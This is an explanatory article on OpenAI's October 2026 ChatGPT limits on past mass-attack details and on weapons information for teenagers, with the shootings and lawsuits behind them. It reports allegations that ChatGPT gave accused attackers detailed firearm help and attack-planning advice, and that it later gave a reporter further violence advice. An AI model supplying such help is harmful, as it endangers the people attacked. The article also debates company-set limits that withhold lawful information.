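# ChatGPT's October 2026 limits on violence and weapons information, for all users and for teenagers

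## What did OpenAI announce, and which limits apply at every age?

On 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced new limits on what ChatGPT tells people about violence. ChatGPT will give users of every age less detail about past mass attacks and the people who carried them out. OpenAI also announced stricter limits on practical information about weapons and security systems, but only for users it believes are under 18. These stricter limits do not apply to adults who have verified their age.

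OpenAI wrote in its announcement, "These limits apply regardless of a user's age or reason for asking." The sentence refers only to the mass-attack limits, but it makes them easy to confuse with the rules for teenagers. The next day, the technology news site The Next Web quoted half of it in a headline, "ChatGPT teen safety: limits apply 'regardless of a user's age'", which reads as though adults will now get the teenagers' rules.

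### How the headline went wrong

The article itself does not make this mistake. Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT teen safety*, began with the weapons limits for teenagers, then covered mass attacks under a subheading that ends "for everyone", and quoted OpenAI's sentence only there. The headline on the page, "OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks", is also accurate. The Next Web supplies the faulty title to search engines and social networks, where many people see a title and never open the article. Constantin calls the whole announcement the "ChatGPT teen safety update", so the most likely explanation is that someone took that label and attached a quotation that applies to only one part of the announcement.

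Other outlets distinguished the rule for teenagers from the measures for all users. Chen (2026), in *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms*, described the weapons rule as one for teenagers and noted that it applies even when a question "appears harmless". *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026), a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, also described the weapons rule as applying only to teenagers. It separately listed OpenAI's plans to end some chats automatically and pause some accounts for all users.

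The mass-attack limits are the only content limits that apply to every adult, whatever that person has written. ChatGPT will also end a chat, or OpenAI will pause an account, but only after a user has shown signs of fixating on violence.

### ChatGPT for Teens, age prediction and the Model Spec

ChatGPT is a program that answers questions and converses in ordinary language. Since 18 August 2026 it has had a version for adolescents, ChatGPT for Teens, with stronger protections and extra parental controls. OpenAI explained in *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* that users get this version if they state an age between 13 and 17 or if its system estimates that they are under 18.

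That automated estimate, called age prediction, relies on behaviour and other signals, so it can change which limits apply to someone who never gave an age. It can also be wrong. In an earlier post on the plan, *Building towards age prediction*, OpenAI argued that ChatGPT should answer a 15-year-old differently from an adult, and said it puts teenagers' safety ahead of privacy and freedom when those principles conflict. The teen weapons limits follow that priority fairly directly, since they withhold information from teenagers who have given no cause for worry.

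The Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave, includes principles for users under 18. According to ConnectSafely's *AI for youth shouldn't just be powerful, it must be safe*, these principles draw on developmental science and expert advice and stress early intervention. OpenAI's *Safety* page lists an updated Model Spec on 29 October and the announcement of the violence limits the next day, titled "Community safety report and new protections for teens".

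### The measures one by one

In that post, OpenAI also disclosed that it had made more than 200 law enforcement referrals between July and September 2026. These are reports to the police or another authority about users who may harm others. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, pointed out that OpenAI gave no figure for any earlier quarter and no count of arrests or charges. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell whether referrals are rising or how often they prevent harm. OpenAI also promised to publish a Community Safety Report every six months from early 2027.

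The rest of the post covered ChatGPT's answers, users' accounts and parents. The table below follows Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), which goes through the post measure by measure. Bot Mutiny relied only on OpenAI's page and did not test ChatGPT, so the table gives OpenAI's own description of its plans.

| Measure | Who it covers | Status on 30 October 2026 |
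|---|---|---|
| Mass-attack limits: less detail about past mass attacks and the attackers | Users of every age, whatever their reason for asking | Rolling out "in the next few weeks" |
| More cautious answers, where information could be misused, after warning signs of possible violence | Users whose recent chats show such signs | Rolling out "in the next few weeks" |
| Automatic ending of a chat that shows fixation on violence or on seriously harming someone | Users of every age | Rolling out "in the next few weeks" |
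| Account pause, which may follow when ChatGPT has ended several chats for that reason | Users of every age | Rolling out "in the next few weeks" |
| Teen weapons limits: no practical information about weapons and security systems that a user could misuse | Users OpenAI believes are under 18, even with no sign of violent intent | Rolling out "in the next few weeks", though OpenAI also wrote that it was "working to apply" stricter limits to this group |
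| Stronger age prediction, which keeps assessing new signals | Users whose age OpenAI estimates; it moves those it judges to be under 18 into ChatGPT for Teens | In force |
| Alert to parents when OpenAI bans a teenager's account over violence | Parents with a linked account, one joined to the teenager's | In force since July 2026 |
| Alert to parents when OpenAI pauses a teenager's account for repeatedly discussing violence | Parents with a linked account | OpenAI is working on it |

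The last column repeats because OpenAI gave one timeline for all the safeguards, saying they "will begin rolling out in the next few weeks". It gave no date for any single measure, and the rollout may take much longer to reach every user.

The status of the teen weapons limits is the least clear. In one passage OpenAI wrote that it was placing further limits on the weapons information teenagers can receive. In another, about warning signs, it wrote that it was "working to apply those stricter limits when we predict someone is under 18". Both passages may describe one rule, under which teenagers get by default the caution that adults get only after warning signs. Constantin and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Tightens ChatGPT Weapons Rules for Teens and Adds Violence Safeguards* (2026) both treated the teen limits as part of the general rollout, which is the more natural reading. But OpenAI also used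 "working to" for the unfinished parent alerts, so some of the stricter treatment of teenagers may have been further off than the coverage suggested.

OpenAI has not defined "warning signs", and wrote that it was still working on how to recognise them reliably. It already bans the accounts of people who it finds have broken its rules on violent activity, and the account pause is a milder penalty in addition to those bans.

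### Where intent still counts

Six months earlier, in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), OpenAI had described a different approach to the subject, which depended a good deal on what the user seemed to intend. The company wrote that people raise violence with ChatGPT for many reasons: they want to understand the news, they are frightened or angry, or they are writing fiction or reading history. OpenAI said that it trains ChatGPT to distinguish these conversations from ones that are moving towards threats.

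The October announcement applies limits regardless of intent in two areas. The limits on information about past mass attacks apply whatever the user's "reason for asking", so they cover even a historian with an obvious scholarly purpose. For weapons and security systems, the limits apply regardless of intent only to users who are under 18 or who OpenAI thinks are under 18. Elsewhere, OpenAI keeps its older approach, in which more cautious answers, ended chats and account pauses all depend on signs in what a person has written.

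The error in The Next Web's title matters because applying the teen weapons limits at every age would have withdrawn practical information about locks, alarms and firearms from everyone, including hunters, locksmiths and novelists. OpenAI did not announce such a change for adults.

### Three users, two questions

Three hypothetical users have written nothing to ChatGPT that suggests violence. The first is a 40-year-old whose account ChatGPT treats as an adult's. The second is 15 and uses ChatGPT for Teens. The third is also 40, but age prediction has misclassified her as a teenager and put her in ChatGPT for Teens.

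All three users ask which weapons the attacker used in a well-known mass shooting and how he obtained them. The mass-attack limits apply to all three, so ChatGPT should decline to supply those details, even though they may be easy to find online. It makes no difference that one user is 15 and another is an adult placed in the wrong age group. All three can still ask how the attack affected the victims and their community, or how people might spot the warning signs of another attack.

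Then each asks how a certain kind of door lock works, or how a certain kind of firearm does.

The first user triggers none of the new limits. OpenAI's existing rules on violence still apply to him, but he can still ask an ordinary question about a lock or a gun. As an adult, he is exempt from the teen weapons limits, but the rest of the announcement covers him. If his recent chats contained warning signs, his answer could change, because ChatGPT would be more guarded with anything he might misuse.

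The teen weapons limits apply to the 15-year-old even though his question is innocent. It is harder to predict how much he would still learn. OpenAI's wording covers "practical" information that someone could misuse, which seems to leave room for a general explanation like one in a school physics book, but the company did not say where it draws the line between general and practical. It also did not say whether an everyday door lock counts as a security system, though a lock seems to fit the plain meaning of the words.

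The third user gets the same answer as the 15-year-old until she corrects the mistake, though her account stays active. She can see how ChatGPT has classed her by opening the settings, choosing her account and looking under "Age". According to OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, that entry shows an age category and does not let her edit her date of birth. To leave the teen version, she has to confirm that she is an adult through Persona, the company that verifies ages for OpenAI. ChatGPT then applies the first user's rules to her question about the lock, but it gives the same limited answer as before to her question about the mass shooting, because the mass-attack limits do not depend on age.

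There is no such remedy when a teenager is wrongly treated as an adult. If a 16-year-old gives a false age and age prediction also classifies him as an adult, the teen weapons limits do not apply to him, and he has little reason to report the error. Bot Mutiny noted that OpenAI published no figures on how many adults it wrongly places in the teen version. Rijo also found no commitment to include age prediction error rates in the promised safety reports. The share of users who get the wrong set of rules, in either direction, is therefore unknown.

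### Has the rollout begun?

Counting from 30 October, "the next few weeks" would run to about the end of November, so on OpenAI's timetable at least some of the measures should have started to reach users by early December 2026.

Public confirmation that the violence limits have gone live is harder to find. The news reports about the announcement appeared between 30 October and 2 November, too early to record a launch. The next two entries on OpenAI's list of safety posts, dated 5 and 9 November, concern a cybersecurity model and a tool for stopping AI workloads, not the launch of the limits. The lack of a launch post is weak evidence of delay, because those entries cover only the first ten days and a company can switch on a safeguard without posting about it. Of the items in the table, OpenAI described only stronger age prediction and the July alerts to parents as already working.

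## Why did OpenAI tighten its rules on violence in 2026?

OpenAI announced the October limits after almost nine months of pressure over mass shootings. The attacker in a Canadian school shooting and the man accused of a shooting at a Florida university had both used ChatGPT. By the end of October, victims, a Canadian province and nine US states had sued the company. OpenAI does not appear to have named any of these cases as its reason for the new limits.

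Critics accuse OpenAI of failing to warn the police about a dangerous user. They also say ChatGPT gave such users practical help or encouragement. Early in the year, OpenAI mostly made promises about reporting to the police, but most of the October measures restrict what ChatGPT will say or how long it will continue a conversation.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a rural town in British Columbia. The victims were two relatives, killed at home, and five pupils and a member of staff at the secondary school. The attacker also died, and 27 other people were injured. The Next Web's *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026) described the attack as Canada's deadliest school shooting since 1989.

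OpenAI had detected the attacker's ChatGPT account eight months earlier, in June 2025. O'Leary (2026), its vice president of global policy, described the company's response in a letter on 26 February to Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for artificial intelligence. After an automated system detected the account, human reviewers considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not report it because, O'Leary wrote, it had not found "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold.

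The ban didn't keep the attacker off ChatGPT, because OpenAI's system for catching banned users who return missed a second account. The company found that account only after the attacker's name became public, and then passed it to the police. Harrison Dupré (2026) wrote in *OpenAI Just Published an Absolutely Bizarre Blog Post* that OpenAI's own customer service had encouraged banned users to open new accounts, which would have undercut such bans.

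O'Leary also wrote that OpenAI had since made its criteria for law enforcement referrals more flexible, and that the company would report the same account if it discovered it today. She said OpenAI had brought in outside experts to refine those criteria "several months ago", which suggests the company had begun to loosen them before the shooting. She did not mention any review of accounts that OpenAI had banned under the older, stricter test. Such a review might have brought this account back to the company's attention.

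### Who wanted to tell the police?

Fortune (2026) reported in March that OpenAI said it had considered alerting the police and decided against it. O'Leary's letter is consistent with that, since it describes a human review of whether to alert them, but she did not mention any disagreement among the staff.

In one case, reported by the Wall Street Journal and summarised by The Next Web, about a dozen OpenAI employees reviewed conversations that described scenarios involving gun violence. Some saw an imminent risk of serious harm and recommended contacting the Canadian police. OpenAI's leaders decided that the case did not meet what a company spokesperson later called a "higher threshold" for reporting.

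*New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that some of the people now suing OpenAI say its investigators found a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). Complaints filed in September allege that the global affairs team, which handles public relations and is led by Chris Lehane, overruled the investigators. A teacher who filed one of these complaints attributed the decision to Lehane or someone under him "on information and belief", a legal phrase for what a plaintiff believes but does not know first-hand. She also alleged that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, ratified it.

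Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane had any part in the original decision. He said the investigators report to him, not to Lehane, and that neither politics nor public relations influences their decisions. The parts of his statement that Bond quoted do not address the Journal's central finding, that reviewers recommended a report.

Outsiders can't easily judge which side was right about the threat. The conversations were not public when The Next Web wrote about the case in late April. David Eby, British Columbia's premier, said he had not asked what was in them, to avoid compromising the police investigation.

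### The ministers' meeting, the letter and the apology

Canadian ministers met OpenAI on 24 February, two weeks after the shooting. Solomon led the discussion, and the ministers responsible for public safety, justice and identity also took part. O’Leary wrote her letter two days later and made four commitments in it:

- OpenAI would keep improving its referral criteria with the Canadian government and experts, and would be open about its reporting to the police.
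- It would set up direct points of contact with Canadian police.
- ChatGPT would direct people in distress to help in their own country or region.
- OpenAI would get better at detecting people who return after a ban, and would periodically reassess the thresholds its automated systems use to detect possible violence.

She also offered to work with the government and other companies on how AI models should respond to possible violence, including "unique considerations for youth". But she did not promise to restrict information about weapons or past attacks, for teenagers or anyone else. Solomon said the commitments did "not go far enough".

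Altman then apologised in a letter to the community dated 23 April. He wrote that he was "deeply sorry" OpenAI had not told the police about the account it banned in June 2025, The Next Web reported. The tone was markedly different from February, when OpenAI had presented its decision not to tell them as a correct application of its threshold at the time. Altman did not mention the employees who had reportedly wanted to call the police, and he announced no new policy. Eby called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient".

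On 28 April, OpenAI published the post on community safety that set out its intent-based approach to violence. It opened with mass shootings and bombing attempts but named no case. Harrison Dupré found the omission bizarre because reporters were already asking OpenAI to comment on seven new lawsuits over the Tumbler Ridge shooting. The lawsuits became public the next day, and she thought they had almost certainly prompted the post. That is plausible given the dates, but OpenAI had been under pressure over the shooting for two months and might have written something similar anyway.

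### The Florida State University case

A gunman killed two people and wounded several others at Florida State University in April 2025, ten months before the Tumbler Ridge shooting. The man accused of the attack was 20. The complaint in this case is mainly about ChatGPT's answers.

Harrison Dupré described chat logs that the news site Florida Phoenix had obtained. The accused man asked ChatGPT whether the perpetrator of an earlier mass killing had been right, and whether a shooting at the university would make the news. Shortly before the attack, he asked for practical help with a firearm, and ChatGPT reportedly gave him detailed instructions. If the logs are accurate, he asked about both subjects that OpenAI restricted in October, past attacks and weapons.

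Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI over the shooting. In April, The Next Web described it as the first criminal investigation into any AI company. WFSU News' *Florida's Attorney General wants to stop OpenAI development* (2026) dates the state's civil suit to 1 June. The suit covers more than the shooting, and according to Bond, Florida alleges that OpenAI and Altman marketed ChatGPT as safe and reliable, including for children, and failed to warn users that it could be dangerous.

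On 28 September Uthmeier asked the judge for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from developing new models until it had added safety measures (Kveglis, 2026, *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*). The request does not seem to have halted the company's work, since OpenAI announced a new cybersecurity model on 5 November. In August a survivor of the shooting had also sued OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies in federal court (Sutton, 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*).

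### The lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge

The parents of a critically wounded girl filed the first claim in the British Columbia Supreme Court in March, alleging that ChatGPT had helped the attacker plan the shooting. The Next Web reported that the alleged help included advice on which weapons to use and descriptions of earlier mass killings. Of all the allegations about Tumbler Ridge, this one most closely matches what the October limits cover.

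Seven more suits followed on 29 April in federal court in San Francisco, one of them on behalf of the same girl. Michigan Public (2026) reported that the families accused OpenAI of negligence, of providing the attacker with a dangerously defective version of ChatGPT, and of aiding and abetting the shooting. OpenAI replied that it had a "zero tolerance" policy on the use of its tools to assist violence and had already strengthened its safeguards.

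Another 30 people who had been at the school, including pupils, teachers and a principal, sued on 2 September. By then OpenAI was trying to move the American litigation to Canada. MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026) summarised the company's argument that much of the evidence about causation is in British Columbia, as are the victims, police, mental-health providers and school officials, and that a California court can't compel these people to give evidence.

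The plaintiffs will probably find it hard to prove causation wherever the cases are heard. To show that OpenAI's silence caused the deaths, they would need to persuade a court that a report in June 2025 would probably have led the police to act, and that this would have prevented an attack eight months later. OpenAI also points to other institutions that dealt with the attacker, and told the court that the suits would overlap with Canada's examination of "its own institutions and policy choices".

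British Columbia took its own legal action. In July, the Government of British Columbia (2026) announced that it had hired lawyers to pursue OpenAI for failing to notify the police. On 2 September, the Government of British Columbia (2026) said it was still exploring its legal options and accused the company of making "no meaningful efforts" to address the harm. Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting* that the province had sued OpenAI by 22 September.

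### The eight states

On 14 October the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. All but Arizona's are Republicans. The states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable so that people would trust it, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions and gave dangerous medical advice. They also allege that ChatGPT helped users plan violent attacks, including mass shootings, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), a report from the newsletter Platformer.

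Much of the states' case concerns children. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reported Arizona's claim that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information with it and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents. OpenAI answered that it had built "industry-leading" protections for different ages, but accepted that no system is perfect. It said that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT do so for learning, information, skill-building or productivity, and that it wanted to work with the states on rules for the whole industry, "not just one company".

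The states are relying on consumer protection laws, which had recently proved effective against Meta. In August, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state over harm to children and promised stronger safety measures on Facebook and Instagram. OpenAI could therefore expect the states to demand changes to ChatGPT as well as money. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that they have asked for court orders requiring stronger protections for users, along with penalties and damages.

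| Case | Begun | Position when last reported |
|---|---|---|
| Parents of a wounded girl, British Columbia Supreme Court | March 2026 | Filed; a suit for the same girl followed in San Francisco |
| Tumbler Ridge victims and witnesses, federal court in San Francisco | 7 suits on 29 April, 30 more on 2 September | OpenAI was asking the judge to send litigation to Canada (2 September) |
| Province of British Columbia | By 22 September 2026 | Filed |
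| Florida's criminal investigation | By April 2026 | Still open (2 September) |
| Florida's civil suit | 1 June 2026 | State had asked for a temporary halt to new models (28 September) |
| Florida State University survivor, federal court | August 2026 | Filed |
| Eight states, each in its own courts | 14 October 2026 | Filed |

None of the coverage of these cases, which runs to mid-October, reports a ruling on whether OpenAI is liable.

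### Did any law require OpenAI to act?

The Next Web reported in late April that no Canadian law required AI companies to report threats they found on their platforms. OpenAI's promises to the ministers were therefore apparently voluntary, and it could withdraw them.

Neither of the two Canadian bills that people usually mention became law, and it is doubtful that either would have created such a duty. Bill C-27 contained the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, a general framework for regulating AI that many came to consider inadequate. Bill C-63, the Online Harms Act, was written for social media platforms, not private chatbot conversations. The federal government had also introduced a newer "lawful access" bill to help the police obtain data from foreign companies, but it did not specifically require those companies to report threats. A federal task force was due to make preliminary recommendations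 on reporting by the summer of 2026.

The Government of British Columbia (2026) called on Ottawa to set national standards with "clear reporting thresholds" for all AI companies, which also suggests that no such thresholds existed. *British Columbia Is Suing OpenAI. Winning Is the Hard Part* (Lee, 2026), a lawyer's commentary, described the province's legal theory as new and the obstacles to it as real.

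The evidence about the United States is less direct. The plaintiffs there rely mainly on general negligence, product defect and consumer protection law. No report of their suits mentions a statute that requires a chatbot company to report threats of violence. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, criticised the reliance on self-regulation instead of mandatory reporting, and told Bond that there was nothing close to "a meaningful regulatory regime" with independent authority over these companies. This suggests that no federal reporting duty existed in September 2026, but the coverage of these cases may have omitted a narrower state law or a pending bill.

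There is even less evidence that a law prompted the limits on ChatGPT's answers. The reports on the October announcement mention no legal requirement to withhold details of past attacks or information about weapons. The lawsuits could still lead to binding rules if a judge ordered changes to ChatGPT or OpenAI agreed to some in a settlement.

### What the timing supports

OpenAI announced the limits 16 days after the eight states sued, but the lawsuits can't explain the whole programme because much of the work had started earlier. OpenAI had promised in April to say more about how it recognises subtle warning signs, had been alerting parents to some account bans since July, and had launched ChatGPT for Teens in August. The lawsuits may have affected when OpenAI made the announcement, or how much it included.

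The clearest documented link is with Tumbler Ridge. In February O'Leary promised openness about OpenAI's reports to the police, and in October the company published a quarterly count of those reports and promised a regular Community Safety Report. Even this link is inferred from the similarity between what O'Leary promised and what OpenAI later did.

The evidence that either case led to the mass-attack limits is more circumstantial. The limits restrict the kind of material that ChatGPT allegedly gave the Tumbler Ridge attacker, and they cover a subject that the accused man in Florida apparently raised. But OpenAI could have chosen the same limits without either case if it was worried that attackers imitate earlier ones.

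The two shootings are a weaker explanation for the teen weapons limits. The Tumbler Ridge attacker was 18 at the time of the shooting and the accused man in Florida was 20, so a rule for under-18s would not have covered either in the days before the attacks unless age prediction had wrongly classified them as minors. The states' complaints about children and OpenAI's existing plans for a separate teenage version are likelier explanations.

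Constantin mentions no shooting or lawsuit in her report on the October announcement. Of the passages she quoted, the closest to an explanation is a general remark that violence safeguards require "solving novel problems in recognizing risk and responding appropriately". The other coverage also contains no statement from OpenAI tying the limits to a particular case. OpenAI faces so many lawsuits that it has good reason to avoid naming one, whatever its motive, so the omission reveals little about why it acted.

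## What will ChatGPT no longer tell anyone about past mass attacks?

Under limits that apply to every user, ChatGPT is to stop reconstructing past mass attacks. It is also to withhold which weapons and equipment an attacker used and how the attacker got them, and to avoid detailed comparisons of how much harm different attacks caused.

ChatGPT will still answer questions about victims, communities and warning signs. *ChatGPT limitará la información que ofrece sobre ataques masivos* (2026), a report by the Spanish news agency Europa Press, adds that, according to OpenAI, people can still use ChatGPT to understand the events themselves. An answer about a school shooting could therefore describe the town's grief, the changes the school made and the signs classmates noticed beforehand, but contain little about the shooting itself.

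### How much detail is too much?

Some of the coverage makes the rule sound firmer than OpenAI did. Constantin wrote that ChatGPT "will not reconstruct an attack", but the statement that Europa Press quotes uses a verb closer to "restrict". The Chinese technology site IT Home (IT之家), in *OpenAI：ChatGPT可自动终止表现出暴力执念的对话* (2026), described what ChatGPT will still provide as extremely condensed. The difference matters even for simple questions. Under OpenAI's wording, ChatGPT might say that an attacker had a rifle but leave out the model, or it might say nothing about the weapon.

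OpenAI's restrictions on weapons details probably cover even a single question about the gun used in a past mass attack. Bot Mutiny paraphrased them as applying to questions about past mass attacks in general. EconoTimes described them more narrowly, as applying when someone asks ChatGPT to reconstruct an attack. But if ChatGPT answered single questions freely, a user could reconstruct the attack by asking them one after another.

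OpenAI explains in the rule that it limits comparisons of harm because they could make an attacker more notorious. Europa Press and IT之家 both use this reason to describe the comparisons themselves, so the limit seems to cover only comparisons that could have this effect, such as ranking attackers by the number of people they killed. A count of deaths per decade that names nobody probably falls outside the limit.

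The Florida State University case suggests why OpenAI might worry about such comparisons. OECD's *ChatGPT Used to Plan and Execute Florida State University Shooting* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, reports that the accused man used ChatGPT to find out roughly how many victims it takes to attract media attention. Researchers have studied for years the separate question of whether publicity leads to new attacks.

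OpenAI's examples do not include an attacker's name, motives or writings, but these may still fall under its more general promise of less detail about "the people who carried them out", as Bot Mutiny words it. ChatGPT might or might not name the attacker when someone asks who committed a famous attack.

### The rule before October

In its April post on community safety, OpenAI said it trained its models to refuse requests for instructions, tactics or planning that could meaningfully enable violence. It also aimed to allow neutral questions asked for "factual, historical, educational, or preventive reasons", while leaving out detailed operational instructions. OpenAI cited the principles in its Model Spec, which it summarised as maximising helpfulness and user freedom while minimising the risk of harm through "sensible defaults".

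OpenAI's separate *Usage policies* (2025) banned people from using its services for terrorism or violence, or to develop, procure or use weapons. Asking about a past attack doesn't violate any of those bans.

Even in April, a good purpose did not entitle a user to instructions for an attack, but it did help them get historical facts. ChatGPT would probably have answered a neutral question about an attacker's weapon, because a fact about a past event is not in itself an instruction. Under the October rule, ChatGPT limits its answer because of the subject, even when the question is innocent.

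The April rule was mainly about answers that would make someone more capable of violence. It gave little reason to withhold a comparison of death tolls, which doesn't teach anyone how to carry out an attack. The October rule restricts such comparisons because they might enhance an attacker's reputation.

ChatGPT may not follow all of these limits yet. EconoTimes reported that OpenAI's current models do not fully reflect its revised guidance, apparently referring to the October update to the Model Spec. The coverage does not mention whether the new Model Spec contains the mass-attack limits.

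### Six people with questions

The table applies OpenAI's published wording to six imaginary people. Its entries are interpretations of the rule, not a record of ChatGPT's answers, and OpenAI may decide some of these cases differently.

| Who asks | Question | Likely treatment | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pupil | How did the attack affect the town in the years afterwards? | Allowed | OpenAI says people can still ask about effects on communities |
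| Historian | How do these five attackers compare in the number of people they killed? | Limited | The answer would compare harm and rank the attackers |
| Journalist | How did the attacker get the gun? | Limited | OpenAI's wording covers how attackers obtained weapons |
| Novelist | Can you write a scene about an invented shooting that closely resembles a real one? | Unclear | The rule concerns past attacks, but the scene could reproduce details of one |
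| Bereaved relative | What happened in the building, minute by minute, on the day my brother died? | Limited | The answer would reconstruct the attack |
| Threat-assessment officer, who judges whether someone may become violent | What had people noticed about earlier attackers in the weeks before? | Allowed | OpenAI says people can still learn to recognise warning signs |

The journalist's question is awkward for OpenAI because it is about public policy. Voters have an interest in knowing whether a dealer skipped a background check or a parent left a gun cabinet unlocked. ChatGPT could presumably still explain how background checks work and what reforms followed the attack, but it would have to be vague about the failure that prompted those reforms.

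The relative has the strongest personal claim to the facts, but explaining who she is would not help her get them from ChatGPT. An inquest or public inquiry would probably give her a more reliable account, and the published wording does not stop ChatGPT from telling her where to find one.

The limits could affect even the officer's question. Warning signs can include a growing interest in earlier killers or a sudden effort to get a weapon, so a good answer has to touch on subjects that OpenAI restricts. ChatGPT can describe such patterns across many cases without saying how any one attacker armed himself. An officer who wants a detailed case study will need another source.

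### Why ignore age and purpose?

OpenAI does not appear to have explained this choice. The most likely reason for disregarding a user's purpose is that ChatGPT cannot check it. A historian and a person planning an attack can type the same question, and either can add that it is for a book. If ChatGPT accepted that claim, the person planning an attack could get the answer by making it.

Judging intent from the rest of a conversation is also difficult. In May, after OpenAI had described its work on recognising dangerous conversations, a reporter for Mother Jones (2026) tested ChatGPT's limits on violence and received "plenty of further advice".

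Users can also easily misstate their age, but OpenAI already has an age check that lets misclassified adults leave the teen version. It could have used the same check to exempt verified adults from the mass-attack limits, so the difficulty of checking doesn't fully explain why those limits apply to all ages.

A better explanation is that being an adult doesn't show that someone is harmless. Mother Jones listed four attacks since 2025 by people who allegedly used ChatGPT to fixate on grievances and plan violence. Three of the attackers were 18, 20 and 37, and the other was a teenager at a school in Finland. Four cases are too few to show how common such behaviour is at different ages, but an exemption for adults would have covered three of these four attackers.

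Checking why people want such material is possible but takes work. After the Christchurch mosque shootings in March 2019, New Zealand's Chief Censor banned the attacker's manifesto but allowed journalists, researchers and academics to apply for exemptions. To copy that scheme, OpenAI would have to collect proof of occupation from a great many people and decide who counts as a researcher. The pupil and the bereaved relative would probably still not qualify. A single rule for everyone is cheaper to run and easier to predict, but it also denies the information to people with good reasons for wanting it.

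### Who objects, and to what?

The coverage of the announcement quotes no historian, reporter or civil liberties group objecting to the mass-attack limits. Marteklas (2026) makes the opposite complaint in a critical Polish commentary, *OpenAI dba o bezpieczeństwo czy po prostu umywa ręce?* ("Does OpenAI care about safety or is it simply washing its hands?"). She opens by accusing AI companies of shrugging for months at the dangerous instructions their chatbots produced.

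Few people have objected to the limits, but that is weak evidence that the limits do no harm. Most of the coverage appeared within days of the announcement, when few people could have encountered them. The case against the limits has to come partly from the rule itself and partly from arguments about similar restrictions.

### The facts are available elsewhere

One objection to these limits is that the information is available elsewhere. OpenAI itself says that ChatGPT will give less detail even when other online sources supply more. Anyone who wants to know what gun an attacker used can look in a news archive or a court judgment, and a person determined enough to plan a shooting is unlikely to give up because ChatGPT would not answer.

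ChatGPT can combine scattered details into one account, compare attacks on request and answer follow-up questions for as long as the user likes. For someone fixated on past killers, that could be more absorbing than searching through old newspapers.

This reply justifies limits on long reconstructions and rankings better than it justifies withholding a single fact. A one-line answer that names a weapon adds very little to what a search engine provides. OpenAI may have restricted such facts because ChatGPT can't easily distinguish a lone question from the first of twenty, but that enforcement problem doesn't make a single fact dangerous.

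### Adults lose lawful information

Adults can generally read detailed histories of mass killings legally, and many have ordinary reasons to do so. The current version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) refers to the company's commitment to "intellectual freedom to explore, debate, and create with AI". A limit that applies whatever reason the user gives fits poorly with that commitment.

When New Zealand banned the Christchurch manifesto, Stephen Franks, a lawyer who spoke for the country's Free Speech Coalition, objected that suppressing such material was riskier than trusting people to judge it for themselves.

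ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) reported on a study that found major AI models were likely to refuse to criticise restrictive leaders. The details of a massacre are a very different subject, and OpenAI announced its limits, but in both cases people who rely on a chatbot to learn about the world may not notice what it leaves out.

OpenAI's defenders can reply that the company is declining to write something, whereas New Zealand made it illegal to possess a document. Adults can still use books, archives and other websites, so the limits make the information less convenient to find without taking away their right to it.

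This is a fair reply, but it weakens the case for the limits. If a historian loses little because the facts are a quick search away, so does a would-be attacker. To defend the limits, OpenAI has to show that the historian will look the facts up elsewhere, while the would-be attacker may not bother, or may find less encouragement there than in a conversation. That is plausible, particularly for someone who already spends hours talking to ChatGPT, but the coverage of the announcement includes no evidence for it.

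### Research and reporting suffer

The simplest reply to reporters and scholars who object to the limits is that they should not get a weapon's model or the time of a shot from ChatGPT anyway, because chatbots still invent details. Anyone who plans to publish such a fact has to check it against court records or an official inquiry.

The reply works less well for routine research. If a reporter uploads a 400-page inquiry report and asks ChatGPT for a timeline of the attack, the facts would come from her document, so ChatGPT would be less likely to invent them and she could check each entry against the page. But a timeline is also a reconstruction of a past attack, and OpenAI's published wording contains no exception for it. A scholar who wants a foreign court judgment translated could have the same problem.

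An exception for documents that users supply would answer much of this objection. A person fixating on an attack could upload a document too, which is some risk, but that person would already have the details. OpenAI could also let ChatGPT direct people to court records and inquiry reports whenever it limits an answer. Looking these up would take a researcher a few minutes, and ChatGPT would not have to write the account itself.

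### What counts as a mass attack?

OpenAI does not appear to have defined "mass attack". American researchers use several definitions of a mass shooting. Some require four deaths, while others count any incident in which a gunman shoots four people. "Mass attack" is broader and could also include bombings, stabbings and attacks with vehicles. It is unclear whether it covers attacks that failed or that the police prevented.

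The published wording sets no time limit either. In 1927 a man blew up a school in Bath, Michigan, and killed dozens of children. Taken literally, the wording means ChatGPT should be as guarded about that bombing as about a shooting last year, although a detailed account of the bombing has been in print for decades.

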